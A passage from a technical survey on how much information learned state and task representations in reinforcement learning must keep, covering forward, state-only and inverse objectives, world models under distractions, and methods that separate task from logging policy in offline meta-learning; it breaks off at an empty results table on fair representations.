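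The Q-function standard is stricter, because equal Q-values imply the same best action but not vice versa. Suppose a corridor has two doors, and pressing a button gives a reward of 10 in the room on the left and 1 in the room on the right. "Press" is the best action in both rooms, so an encoder that merges them can still represent the best policy: go left, then press. But Q-learning, a standard algorithm, values each door by the room behind it, so with the rooms merged it has no basis for preferring the left door. Rakelly and colleagues cite a 2006 proof that Q-learning converges to the optimal policy when the representation is sufficient for the Q-function, although it may take a long time.

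### Forward, state-only and inverse information

Let Z_t be the representation of the state at time t, and A_t the action. Rakelly and colleagues analyse three objectives that many earlier methods use in some form:

| Objective | Formula | What a high value requires |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t) | predicting the next representation from the current one and the action |
| State-only | I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t) | predicting a later representation without knowing the actions |
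| Inverse | I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \| Z_t) | inferring the action from the representations before and after it |

Contrastive predictive coding belongs to the state-only family. The analysis ignores estimation difficulties and assumes that the data come from a policy that reaches every state and tries every action, and that the encoder maximises the objective exactly. An objective counts as sufficient only if every encoder that maximises it is sufficient. The forward objective is sufficient for any reward that depends on the state, but the other two are not.

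The proof for the forward objective starts from its largest possible value, I(S_{t+1}; S_t, A_t), which an encoder can reach by copying the state. The data-processing inequality gives

I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t) ≤ I(S_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t) ≤ I(S_{t+1}; S_t, A_t).

For an encoder that reaches the maximum, all three quantities are equal. Equality on the right means that I(S_{t+1}; S_t | Z_t, A_t) = 0, so the full state adds no information about the next state once Z_t and the action are known. Two states that the encoder merges therefore have the same next-state distribution for every action. Later rewards depend on the present only through the next state, so the two states also have the same expected future return for each action.

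### Rewards that depend on something unpredictable

The return in this proof excludes the current reward and starts with the next one. Suppose the state includes a coin that is flipped at every step, and the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it shows heads. The coin is unpredictable and carries no information about the future, so an encoder can drop it and still maximise forward information. If Q-values include the current reward, as they usually do, they differ by 1 between heads and tails. But this difference is the same for every action, so it doesn't change which action is best.

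Now suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for naming the side the coin currently shows. An agent that sees the coin earns 1 per step, and one that doesn't earns ½ on average. The theorem excludes this case by requiring the reward to depend on the state alone, and Rakelly and colleagues point out that the forward objective can fail without that condition.

One remedy is to make the next observation show whether the answer was right. The coin and the action together then predict 1 bit of the next state, so an encoder that drops the coin no longer reaches the maximum. The theorem also requires the input to be a complete state. A single video frame doesn't show how fast a ball is moving, so no encoder of single frames can supply its speed.

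### Two ways to lose half the return

The counterexample for state-only information has four states, which we can picture as two junctions and two rooms. From either junction the agent can go to either room, and from either room to either junction. One room contains a prize, which the agent reaches by going left from the first junction or right from the second.

Under a random policy, each junction leads to each room half the time. Without the action, the two junctions predict the same future, so merging them costs no state-only information:

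| Encoder | State-only (k = 1) | Forward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four states | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1.0 |
| Merges the junctions | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |

Merging lowers the entropy of the next representation from 2 bits to 1.5, but it also lowers the uncertainty left once the current one is known from 1 bit to 0.5, so their mutual information stays at 1 bit. Rakelly and colleagues obtained the returns with value iteration, which computes the best policy from the transition probabilities. A hand-written policy could avoid most of the loss by always leaving the rooms for the first junction and turning left there. Value iteration on the merged states can't find this policy, because it treats the result of every turn at a junction as a 50/50 chance.

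Inverse information fails because it doesn't require an encoder to keep what the agent cannot control. Suppose a fruit is about to land on the left or the right, and a paddle in the middle can move either way. The paddle's positions before and after the move reveal the action, so the inverse information is 1 bit whether or not the encoder records where the fruit is. If the encoder leaves that out, the agent catches the fruit half the time.

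Rakelly and colleagues' counterexample has the same form, and merging two such states again reduced the return from 1.0 to 0.5. Adding a term for the immediate reward, I(R_t;Z_t), doesn't help, because the merged states give the same immediate reward and differ only in which action will lead to reward later.

### Catching fruit with a frozen encoder

Rakelly and colleagues tested these predictions in *catcher*, a video game in which a paddle moves left or right to catch falling fruit. They collected 50,000 transitions with a random policy and trained an encoder for each objective on 64 × 64 pixel images. They used a contrastive loss for the forward and state-only objectives and an action classifier for the inverse one. They then froze each encoder and trained an agent on its output, with five random seeds.

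Agents with the inverse encoder learned more slowly and reached a lower return, and a decoder trained on the representation located the fruit poorly. The inverse objective permits an encoder to lose the fruit, but an encoder could also satisfy it by keeping the whole image. The researchers therefore added an information penalty, tuned so that it didn't make the actions harder to predict. The experiment shows what happens when an encoder keeps little beyond what the inverse objective requires.

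In a second version of the game, the paddle is a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit, and a single action controls its opening and closing. Suppose that action toggles the gripper, and a random policy uses it half the time. The gripper's current state alone then gives 0 bits about its next state, as does the action alone, but the two together give 1 bit. Forward information includes that bit, which state-only information leaves out.

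The state-only encoder did lose the gripper's state, even without an information penalty. A decoder recovered it about as well as chance, so the best the agent could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The forward encoder worked in both games, performing at least as well as training on the images with reward alone.

The differences grew when the researchers put ten coloured circles behind the game and changed them at random at every step. Training from images with reward alone did badly in both games. The inverse encoder failed in both, and the state-only encoder failed with the gripper. When the circles instead bounced smoothly around the screen in the original game, the inverse encoder still did badly and the forward encoder still worked.

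The inverse encoder still performed poorly when the data came from an optimal policy instead of a random one. Rakelly and colleagues also trained agents to predict nearly optimal Q-values directly. The average error was about the same with sufficient and insufficient encoders, but the insufficient ones led to worse policies. They suggest that small errors in a few states can change behaviour considerably. If so, a low average error doesn't show that an encoder keeps enough information for control.

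### Training the encoder before the policy

Freezing the encoder lets us judge the quality of the representation separately from the agent's ability to learn. Training the encoder separately also doesn't need rewards, and one encoder can serve several tasks. Adam Stooke and colleagues proposed this separation in 2020 with augmented temporal contrast, which trains an encoder to match altered images from a short time apart. Its loss doesn't include the actions, so it belongs to the state-only family.

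The disadvantage is that rewards cannot change a frozen encoder. If its output contains nothing about the gripper, a policy that uses only the current output cannot determine whether the gripper is open. When the encoder and policy learn together, the reward lost by missing a fruit can train the encoder to record the gripper's state, although rewards may be too rare to teach it much else.

Rakelly and colleagues note that an insufficient objective can work well on simulated benchmarks and still fail in a real system. A car doesn't control traffic lights, for example, so an inverse encoder may drop their colour. Whether a state-only encoder keeps enough depends partly on the policy that collected the data. If the environment and that policy are deterministic, the current state determines the action, and the state-only objective is sufficient.

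### The cost of keeping everything predictable

The forward objective works for every reward function of the state because it keeps all predictable information, including details that no task needs. Suppose a screen behind the game plays a loop of 1,024 different frames. Each frame determines the next, so the loop adds 10 bits of forward information, and an encoder must keep all 10 to maximize the objective.

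An encoder with unlimited capacity could keep both the loop and the fruit, but in practice InfoNCE may barely reward it for doing so. With 256 candidates, the InfoNCE bound cannot exceed 8 bits, and an encoder that records only the loop already reaches about 7.8. Chen and colleagues saw one feature displace others in a similar way when they added random numbers to images. Rakelly and colleagues warn that a more complex moving background could lead an encoder of limited capacity to represent the background and miss the fruit.

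They conjecture that any representation that serves every policy must hold at least as much information as the smallest one that maximises the forward objective. A representation can be smaller if the designer knows something about the decisions it has to support, and much of the work since 2025 uses such knowledge.

### Identifying a situation and knowing what to do

Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, study agents in conditions that change between episodes, such as a robot carrying an unknown load. Let C be the hidden condition and O a short window of recent experience. They define these properties of a code Z computed from O:

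- Observation sufficiency: I(C;Z) = I(C;O), so the code keeps everything the window reveals about the condition.
- Weak control sufficiency: some policy that uses the code earns as much as the best policy that knows C.
- Strong control sufficiency: the optimal Q-values given the code equal those given C, for every state and action.

If the window identifies C with certainty, observation sufficiency and weak control sufficiency together imply the strong form. Gu and colleagues also argue that strong control sufficiency always implies observation sufficiency. Their proof assumes that conditions with different rewards or dynamics have different Q-values, which need not be true. If the hidden condition also set the speed of the clouds behind the robot, two conditions that differed only in cloud speed could have identical Q-values, and the code would not have to distinguish them.

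Their method, BCPO, encodes ten steps of states, actions and rewards. It rewards information about C with an InfoNCE loss and penalises information about the window with a weight that rises during training. The policy receives the current state and the code. Gu and colleagues trained it on simulated bodies with masses scaled by 0.75 to 2, then tested it on scales from 0.5 to 2.5. In the cart-pole task, the scaling also applied to the length of the pole. These are average returns over five seeds, compared with a policy that receives the whole uncompressed window and one that trains under random conditions without any window:

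| Task | Numbers in the state | BCPO | Whole window | No window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5 | 365 | 419 | 384 |
| Hopper | 11 | 1,234 | 1,477 | 1,266 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 1,652 | 1,742 | 1,716 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 3,129 | 2,178 | 2,450 |
| Ant | 105 | 1,965 | 102 | 1,685 |
| Humanoid | 348 | 2,106 | 698 | 2,018 |

BCPO had the best score of the eight methods on the last three tasks, although the text claims it dominates five of the six. On Humanoid it beat the nearest competitor by only about 1%. Compression seems most useful when the window is very large, but size doesn't fully explain when it helps. Walker2d and HalfCheetah have states of the same size, and the uncompressed window did better on one and worse on the other.

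A representation can also keep less by preserving only the value of a situation, V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s,a). *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park et al., 2026) shows that this can discard the information needed to choose an action. Suppose an agent on a line can step left or right towards a goal. Its distance from the goal determines V* exactly. But if the goal is equally likely to be one step to the left or right, the distance gives 0 bits about which way to go.

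Their test case is a robot with two policies. A high-level policy sets a subgoal, and a low-level policy chooses the movements. The code Z for a goal G passes between them. Hyeon and colleagues call the code action-sufficient if

I(A;G|S,Z) = 0,

where A is the optimal action in state S. They train the encoder together with the low-level policy to predict good actions. With data from an optimal policy, the average logarithmic loss is H(A|S,G) plus an excess that is at least I(A;G|S,Z). A loss close to its minimum therefore guarantees that little information about the action is missing.

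A 4 × 4 grid with two cubes is small enough to calculate every information term, which allowed an exact test of the idea. Success was much more closely related to how much action information was missing than to how much value information was missing. A code that recorded only the direction of the goal did well, although it had lost the distances needed to calculate the value.

They also replaced the value-trained code in an existing method with their own. These are success rates in percent on simulated manipulation tasks:

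| Task | Code trained to predict value | Code trained to predict actions |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26 | 42 |
| Three cubes | 16 | 41 |
| Four cubes | 1 | 28 |
| Cubes, from images | 5 | 53 |
| Mixed scene, from images | 23 | 53 |

Passing the whole goal to the low-level policy loses no information, but it reached only 23% on three cubes. The high-level policy has to predict whatever the low-level policy receives, and irrelevant detail makes that harder. Factors other than the code also limit performance. A simpler method without subgoals reached 69% on two cubes.

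### World models and uncontrolled objects

A world model predicts how a representation will change after each possible action, so an agent can plan by comparing predicted outcomes with a goal. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that such representations may keep features that are easy to predict and discard information that matters for control. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) argues that representations used for forecasting need different tests from those used for making decisions. Its example is MuZero, which learns its model from rewards and policies alone and can succeed while discarding visual detail.

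Forward information equals H(Z_{t+1}) − H(Z_{t+1}|Z_t,A_t). Training a world model only to reduce its prediction error targets only the second term, and the model can succeed by giving every image the same representation. LeWorldModel (LeWM), introduced in 2026, prevents this by encouraging the representations to follow a Gaussian distribution.

*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) instead uses an inverse loss, which trains the model, SMWM, to also infer each action from the representations before and after it. In a toy world with a controlled dot and a randomly moving dot, the encoder represented the controlled dot but not the random one. SMWM roughly matched the Gaussian method on three two-dimensional control tasks. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, it reached the goal 84% of the time, compared with 59% for the Gaussian method.

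In the Push-T task, the agent has to push a T-shaped block, which it can influence only by touching it. The analysis of inverse information suggests that a representation might lose information about such an object. A linear predictor explained 66% of the variation in the block's orientation using SMWM's representation, compared with 93% using the Gaussian method's. With a small neural network, the figures were 88% and 99%, so SMWM's representation contained much of the information, but in a form that was harder to extract. Ivashkov and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard information that later tasks need, and they consider this a feature.

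The encoder in *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) keeps what the agent controls in 128 outputs and everything else in a separate 64. The actions must be recoverable from the first group, and an opposing loss discourages the second group from encoding them. Planning uses only the first group.

They compared the three models with and without two coloured rectangles sliding along the edge of the image. These are success rates in percent:

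| Task | LeWM, plain | LeWM, rectangles | SMWM, plain | SMWM, rectangles | CF-JEPA, plain | CF-JEPA, rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (jointed arm) | 86 | 7 | 66 | 10 | 61 | 48 |
| Push-T | 96 | 1 | 83 | 86 | 78 | 87 |
| Robot arm and cube | 74 | 42 | 84 | 84 | 81 | 85 |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 87 | 33 | 99 | 98 | 95 | 95 |

The rectangles move at constant speed, so they are the kind of predictable nuisance that a forward objective keeps. With rectangles added, LeWM's success rate fell sharply on every task. In Push-T with 64 rectangles, SMWM's success rate fell to 27% and CF-JEPA's to 57%. The figures without rectangles for LeWM and SMWM come from the papers that introduced those methods.

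CF-JEPA did better on Push-T with two rectangles than with none. Byrd and colleagues suspect that without rectangles, there is nothing uncontrollable to record, so the model fills the second part of its representation with information that the planner needs. In support of this, the first part contained more information about the block's position and angle when the model had trained with rectangles.

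The table also weakens the evidence from the cube task. LeWM's own paper reports 74% on this task, while Ivashkov and colleagues measured 59% for the same kind of model. Byrd and colleagues found that success stayed the same when they moved the camera so the robot was out of view. The task's controller needs only a usable representation of the goal, not the current image, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a model represents the scene.

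They therefore added a task in which the model has to infer a robot arm's position from an image that also contains 16 rectangles. CF-JEPA brought the arm to within 3 centimetres of the target in 53% of trials, compared with 38% for SMWM and 36% for LeWM. CF-JEPA's results varied considerably between training runs.

No task in these experiments includes an object like the falling fruit, which matters to the agent but is outside its control. The rectangles never cover or affect anything the agent needs. CF-JEPA could record a fruit in its second part, but the planner would not use that information. Byrd and colleagues assume that uncontrolled things never affect controlled ones, so they say the model would need an extension to handle a person working beside the robot.

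In *TaskSense*, Islam and Huber (2026) apply the filter earlier, by masking parts of the image before the encoder processes them. An inverse loss trains the mask to favour regions that reveal the agent's actions. They report that their model consistently outperforms DreamerV3, a widely used world model, when the images contain distractions. The inverse loss doesn't train the mask to keep a fruit that the agent doesn't control, so only the model's other losses could preserve it.

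### Measuring the loss in decisions

Estimating how many bits a representation keeps about the state doesn't show whether the agent needs them. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, measure the effect on decisions directly. They split a controller's excess loss into three parts:

1. Missing information: the best possible controller using the representation does worse than the best one using the full state.
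2. Restricted rules: the permitted type of controller, such as a linear one, does worse than the best possible controller.
3. Imperfect training: the trained controller does worse than the best one of its type.

When a representation has a finite number of values, we can easily calculate the first part from a table of losses. For each value, we find the single action with the lowest average loss over the states that share it. We then compare the resulting loss with the loss from choosing the best action separately for each state.

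Li and Shen applied this to a controller that decides whether a language model should help, ask for clarification or refuse. The controller received the governing policy and two on/off features from inside the model. On 96 test situations, with losses from 0 to 1 based on human ratings, the missing information raised the lowest achievable average loss by 0.117 with one set of features and 0.108 with another. Better training could not remove this increase, because it comes from the controller's input.

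They also found that checking pairs of states is not enough when several actions can be equally good. Suppose asking and helping are equally good and best in one state, asking and refusing in another, and helping and refusing in a third. Merging any two of these states is harmless because they share a best action. But no action is best in all three, so if an encoder merges them all, the controller will make a mistake in at least one.

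## Can a representation be made independent of something correlated with its task?

In training data, the correct answer is often correlated with something the system should ignore. A robot's logs may pair each task with the habits of the program that performed it, and loan records may pair good credit with age. Unlike a general penalty on I(X;Z), decoupling can target one such variable by making the representation statistically independent of it. But if that variable is correlated with the task, independence also limits how much task information the representation can keep.

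### The cost of full independence

Let T be the answer the task needs, N the unwanted variable and Z the representation. Z has at least as much information about T and N together as about T alone, and the chain rule splits that joint information:

I(Z;T) ≤ I(Z;T,N) = I(Z;N) + I(Z;T|N).

The last term cannot exceed the uncertainty about T that remains once N is known, so

I(Z;T) ≤ I(Z;N) + H(T|N).

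If Z is independent of N, the first term on the right is zero, and Z can hold at most H(T|N) bits about the task.

Suppose T and N are fair bits that agree 90% of the time. A representation independent of N can then carry at most H(T|N) = 0.47 bit about T, less than half of the 1 bit needed for the task. A representation that keeps all of T must carry at least 0.53 bit about N, which is how much a plain copy of T carries.

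A representation independent of N may not reach the limit of 0.47. Let Z be T XOR N, which is 1 when the two bits differ. Z is 1 in 10% of cases whatever the value of N, and the same holds for T, so Z is independent of each bit taken alone. Z by itself therefore gives no information about the task, although someone who also knows N can work out T exactly.

In this example, no encoder can reach the limit. For a code value to show that T is 1 without revealing N, it must cover cases with N = 0 as often as cases with N = 1. Cases with T = 1 and N = 0 make up only 5% of the total, so such a code value can cover at most 10%, and the same holds for T = 0. The best independent encoder therefore reveals T in a fifth of all cases and outputs a blank in the rest:

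| Z | Bits about N | Bits about T | Best guess of T correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of T | 0.53 | 1 | 100% |
| T XOR N | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| T in a balanced fifth of cases, otherwise blank | 0 | 0.2 | 60% |

### Logs that mix the task with the policy

Meta-reinforcement learning trains one agent on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The agent receives a context, which is a short record of transitions, each with a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. An encoder turns the context into a task representation Z, and the agent's policy chooses actions based on the current state and Z. In the offline version, the agent learns only from logs that other policies collected.

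The logs used in offline meta-reinforcement learning depend on both the task and the policy that collected them. Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, give the example of a robot that must reach a different goal in each task. If each log comes from a policy that heads straight for its own goal, an encoder can identify the task from the direction of travel without using the rewards. It will then misidentify the task when the context comes from a policy that moves differently.

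A policy's skill can mislead an encoder in the same way. In *Disentangling Policy from Offline Task Representation Learning via Adversarial Data Augmentation* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the two training tasks are balancing a pendulum under normal gravity and under doubled gravity. The normal-gravity log comes from a policy with an average return of 100, and the doubled-gravity log from one with a return of 50. The test context comes from a policy with a return of 50 under normal gravity. Most of the methods tested did poorly, as one would expect if their encoders had learned to recognise the weaker policy instead of the stronger gravity.

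Contrastive training can encourage this mistake. A 2021 method called FOCAL pulls together the representations of trajectories from the same task and pushes apart those from different tasks. But trajectories from the same task also share the behavior of the policy that collected them. Yuan and Lu tested FOCAL on a simulated cheetah that must run at a target speed, where returns are negative and zero is best. The average return was −38 when the context came from the kind of policy seen in training, and −204 when it came from policies trained on other tasks or at other stages of training.

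The correlation between task and policy is an accident of data collection, and it can disappear at test time. Full independence in the logs is therefore a stricter requirement than the robot needs. It is enough that changing the policy does not change the representation when the task stays the same:

I(Z;N|T) = 0.

An encoder that outputs exactly the task meets this condition, even though its output is correlated with the policy in the logs. But if each task has only one policy, N never varies within a task, so every encoder meets the condition in the logs, including one that recognises only the policy. We therefore cannot tell from the logs alone which kind of encoder training has produced.

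### Negatives with the same state and action

CORRO, the method of Yuan and Lu, compares what different tasks do in response to the same action:

1. Encode each transition (s, a, r, s′) separately, which exposes less of the policy than a whole trajectory does.
2. Take a second transition from the same task as the positive partner.
3. Build each negative from the first transition's state and action, but with the reward and next state that another task would give.
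4. Train the encoder with InfoNCE to pick out the partner.
5. Combine the codes of all transitions in the context as a weighted average, with weights learned together with the policy.

The negatives have exactly the same state and action as the first transition, while the partner usually doesn't. Encoding the state and action therefore makes the partner harder to identify, so the encoder has to rely on the outcome.

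The logs rarely show what another task would have done, so CORRO has to generate the outcomes. One version trains a single generative model on the logs of all tasks. Another adds random noise to the reward, which works only if the tasks differ in their rewards. The returns below are averages over 20 test tasks:

| Environment | FOCAL, familiar policies | FOCAL, unfamiliar | CORRO, familiar | CORRO, unfamiliar |
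|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moving to a goal | −6.1 | −7.3 | −5.2 | −6.4 |
| Ant, target direction | 110 | 54 | 157 | 155 |
| Cheetah, target speed | −38 | −204 | −34 | −90 |
| Walker, altered body and friction | 225 | 193 | 302 | 284 |

The matched negatives seem to explain only a small part of this advantage. Yuan and Lu also tried other sources of negatives, with these returns on unfamiliar policies:

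| Source of negatives | Cheetah | Robot moving to a goal |
|---|---|---|
| One generative model for all tasks | −90 | −9.4 |
| Noise added to the reward | −85 | −6.4 |
| A separate model for each task | −245 | −9.3 |
| Ordinary transitions from other tasks | −98 | −6.5 |

Ordinary transitions, which don't match in state or action, did nearly as well as the best choice in both environments. By contrast, giving FOCAL an InfoNCE loss while it still encoded whole trajectories left its return on the cheetah at −208. Most of the improvement on the cheetah therefore seems to come from encoding single transitions.

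A random policy scores about −9 in the goal-reaching task, so the generative model was useless there. The logging policies move in different directions, so most state–action pairs occur in only one task's log. For those pairs, the model always predicts that task's outcome, so it provides no real negatives.

CORRO can also discard useful evidence. Suppose the reward is zero everywhere except at the goal. Away from the goal, the same action has the same outcome in every task, so only the direction in which an expert moves reveals the task. If the test context also comes from an expert, a representation that ignores this direction is over-compressed.

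### Upper and lower bounds on task information

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Information Theoretic Framework of Context-Based Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, treat these methods as different approximations of one quantity, I(Z;M), where M is the task. Their framework is called UNICORN. Let B be the state and action, which depend mainly on the policy, and O the reward and next state. The chain rule gives

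I(Z;B,O) = I(Z;B) + I(Z;O|B).

Li and colleagues identify FOCAL's objective with the total on the left and CORRO's with the last term, and they state that

I(Z;O|B) ≤ I(Z;M) ≤ I(Z;B,O),

The upper bound follows from the data-processing inequality, because Z depends on the task only through the logged transitions. But an encoder can raise this bound without learning the task, by recording how the policy tends to act.

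The lower bound is weaker than it looks. With the omitted constants restored, the proof gives

I(Z;M) ≥ I(Z;O|B) − H(O|B).

If the outcomes take finitely many values, the right-hand side is never above zero, so the bound guarantees no information about the task. For example, suppose pulling a lever left is rewarded in one task and pulling it right is rewarded in another, and the logged actions are random. An encoder that outputs only the reward has I(Z;O|B) = 1 bit, but the reward alone gives 0 bits about the task. An encoder that combines action and reward also has I(Z;O|B) = 1 bit, and it identifies the task. CORRO's loss favours the second encoder because the partner often involves a different action, so the method is better than this account suggests.

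UNICORN's self-supervised version combines the two quantities:

α I(Z;B,O) + (1 − α) I(Z;O|B) = I(Z;O|B) + α I(Z;B).

A smaller α gives the encoder less incentive to record states and actions. Li and colleagues use FOCAL's distance loss for the first quantity. For the second, they train a decoder to predict the reward and next state from Z, the state and the action. The encoder must compress a trajectory of 200 or 500 steps into between 2 and 40 numbers, depending on the environment, so it can't store every outcome. A supervised version trains a classifier to identify the task from Z. This gives a valid Barber–Agakov bound on I(Z;M), but an encoder can raise the bound just as well by recognising the policy.

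The researchers tested each method with familiar and unfamiliar logging policies. CSRO, a 2023 method, adds a penalty on an estimate of I(Z;B) to FOCAL's loss:

| Method | Cheetah direction, familiar | Unfamiliar | Ant direction, familiar | Unfamiliar | Walker, familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 1,186 | 861 | 217 | 173 | 308 | 286 |
| CORRO | 704 | 245 | 148 | 120 | 277 | 213 |
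| CSRO | 1,180 | 458 | 276 | 233 | 310 | 279 |
| UNICORN, supervised | 1,296 | 1,130 | 250 | 239 | 322 | 312 |
| UNICORN, self-supervised | 1,307 | 1,296 | 267 | 236 | 419 | 407 |

On the cheetah task, unfamiliar policies lowered the self-supervised version's return by less than 1%, compared with 27% for FOCAL and 61% for CSRO. But the results don't support the theory's ranking of the older methods. Li and colleagues argue that CORRO should be more robust than FOCAL because it maximises a lower bound, yet with unfamiliar policies CORRO scored lower than FOCAL in five of the six environments.

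CORRO failed on the ant when the logs came only from expert policies. Its return on unfamiliar policies was −14, compared with 246 for FOCAL and 262 for self-supervised UNICORN. Li and colleagues think the tasks' states and actions overlapped too little for CORRO to generate good negative examples. FOCAL's score also shows that an encoder may use the rewards even when it could identify the task from behaviour.

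Removing all reward for recording states and actions did not give the best results. In the ant task, predicting outcomes alone gave a return of 200 on unfamiliar policies, compared with 236 for the combination. Adding a general compression penalty to prediction alone lowered the return further, and it fell steadily to 143 as the penalty grew.

Even if I(Z;M) could be computed exactly, the representation that maximises it might not give the highest return. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe this as an open problem in *SCRUTINIZE WHAT WE IGNORE*. They also prove a lower bound on how much the return improves when the encoder and policy are trained in turn. The bound falls as the encoder's output changes more, because the policy has learned to act on the old representation. Limiting these changes improved performance in their experiments.

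### Making the logged actions harder to predict

Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, try to remove information about the policy directly. Their method, ER-TRL, appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. Its aim is to reduce what Z reveals about the logged action A in a given state S:

I(Z;A|S) = H(A|S) − H(A|S,Z).

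The first term on the right depends only on the logs, so it is enough to raise the second. Each training step works as follows:

1. Encode the context as Z.
2. Train a generator to produce actions from the state, Z and random noise, and a discriminator to tell these actions from the logged ones.
3. Estimate the entropy of the generated actions from their covariance, as if they followed a Gaussian distribution.
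4. Update the encoder to raise this entropy, with FOCAL's distance loss to keep the tasks apart.

If experts act differently in each task, any representation that identifies the task makes their actions easier to predict. The entropy term penalises this even if the encoder inferred the task from rewards alone. A large weight on this term could therefore remove information about the task as well as the policy, and the distance loss has to prevent that.

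The entropy estimate can also be too high, because its formula assumes a Gaussian distribution, which has the highest possible entropy for a given covariance. If the generated actions are all close to −1 or +1, their spread is large, but their true entropy is much lower than the formula gives. A high estimate therefore doesn't prove that the representation has lost information about the policy.

Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues compared contexts taken from the logs with contexts that the agent collected itself, acting on a default task representation. The second case tests an unfamiliar policy. On this scale, a random agent scores 0 and an expert trained on the single task scores 100:

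| Method | Ant goal, logs | Own context | Ant direction, logs | Own context | Walker mass, logs | Own context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 94 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 54 | 39 |
| CSRO | 95 | 81 | 65 | 55 | 55 | 46 |
| UNICORN | 96 | 79 | 62 | 41 | 57 | 37 |
| ER-TRL | 108 | 93 | 69 | 54 | 78 | 71 |

ER-TRL did better than the other methods on two of these tasks and about as well as CSRO on the third. UNICORN did little better than FOCAL, though it had a larger advantage in its own paper, so its robustness seems to depend on how the unfamiliar context arises.

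The tests also included tasks outside the training range, such as running directions the ant had not encountered in training. With its own context, ER-TRL had the best average in seven of eight environments, and its lead was statistically significant in four. In the eighth, a humanoid running in a target direction, it scored 53, while a method that trains the encoder only to predict returns, without removing anything, scored 59.

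The entropy term should help most when the logging policies differ strongly between tasks. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues found that the gain from the term correlated with the distance between expert policies, at 0.75 on familiar tasks and 0.69 on unfamiliar ones. With so few environments, neither correlation was significant at the 5% level (p = 0.058 and 0.086).

### When each task has its own policy

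The limit shows why narrow logs are such a difficult case. Let N be the logging policy's behaviour, and suppose there are 20 equally likely tasks, so that H(T) is 4.32 bits. The most that a fully decoupled representation can hold about the task depends on how the policies are spread over the tasks:

| Logging scheme | H(T\|N) in bits |
|---|---|
| A different policy for each task | 0 |
| Each policy covers four tasks | 2 |
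| Half of each log from the task's own expert, half from one policy common to all | 2.16 |
| Every policy runs equally often in every task | 4.32 |

In the first row, a representation that is independent of the policy contains nothing about the task either. Changing this takes different data rather than a better loss. Adding more policies per task helps only if policies from different tasks sometimes behave alike. Checkpoints from early in training meet this condition because they all act almost at random.

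Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Data Limitations*, tested the effect of broader logs on FOCAL. They varied only the encoder's training data and always trained the agent's policy on expert logs. The agent then had to collect its own context in the ant-direction task:

| Encoder's training data | Return, training tasks | Return, new tasks |
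|---|---|---|
| One expert per task | 188 | 103 |
| One mediocre policy per task | 236 | 125 |
| Five checkpoints per task | 353 | 213 |

Collecting broader logs may be expensive or unsafe, so Zhou and colleagues also generate them. Their method, GENTLE, learns a model of each task from a single expert log. It draws states from the logs of all tasks, picks actions with the current policy and uses each task's model to predict the reward and next state. The encoder then learns by reconstructing these outcomes. GENTLE's theoretical guarantee requires the states and actions to be independent of the task, which holds only roughly because the policy's actions depend on the task.

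With expert logs, GENTLE scored 596 on the training tasks and 464 on new ones. Without the generated data, it scored 207 and 126, close to FOCAL's scores. A learned model can be wrong about states missing from its own task's log, so GENTLE draws only three states from other logs for each one from the task's own. Training became unstable when this ratio was 12 or more. The method avoids the limit by assuming that each model predicts correctly on states outside its own log.

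ReDA, the method of Jia and colleagues, chooses the generated behaviour adversarially. It trains one extra policy to act in the learned models of all tasks and make them as hard as possible for the encoder to tell apart. A penalty keeps this policy away from situations where the models are uncertain, and a further reward keeps it working on the original task. The encoder then trains with InfoNCE on the resulting data. Since the same policy acts in every task and isn't given the task's identity, its actions in a given state carry no information about the task. The tasks then differ only in how the simulated bodies respond.

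Jia and colleagues recorded data for each task with one, three or five checkpoints and tested the agents with contexts from the checkpoints they had left out. ReDA's average return over 21 sets of tasks with altered gravity or joint damping was 2,845, compared with 2,042 for FOCAL and 1,822 for CORRO. A similar agent without ReDA's generated data or separate encoder training scored 2,189.

More checkpoints didn't always help in these tests. On the cheetah task with altered gravity, FOCAL's return fell from 3,960 with one checkpoint to 2,181 with five. This doesn't contradict the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, because here the agent's policy also trained on the broader logs, which may have included weaker behaviour.

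### Protected attributes and private signals

Researchers in algorithmic fairness use similar methods to remove attributes such as age or gender from a representation. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, derive an upper bound on the information about such an attribute C. Since Z depends only on the input X,

I(Z;C) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;X|C) ≤ I(Z;X) − H(X|C) − E[ log p(X|Z,C) ],

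where p is a decoder that reconstructs the input from Z and C together. Lowering the bound means compressing Z while still allowing reconstruction. The decoder receives C separately, so Z doesn't need to contain it.

The common alternative is to train an adversary to predict C from Z, and to train the encoder to make the adversary fail. The adversary's average loss is at least H(C|Z), so H(C) minus that loss is only a lower bound on I(Z;C), and a better adversary might still find information about C that this one missed. The opposing loss in CF-JEPA, which discourages part of a world model from encoding actions, has the same weakness.

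On US census data, Moyer and colleagues predicted whether a person was above a financial threshold and treated gender as the protected attribute. They then trained a new classifier to recover gender from each representation:

| Method | Gender recovered (%) | Financial prediction correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
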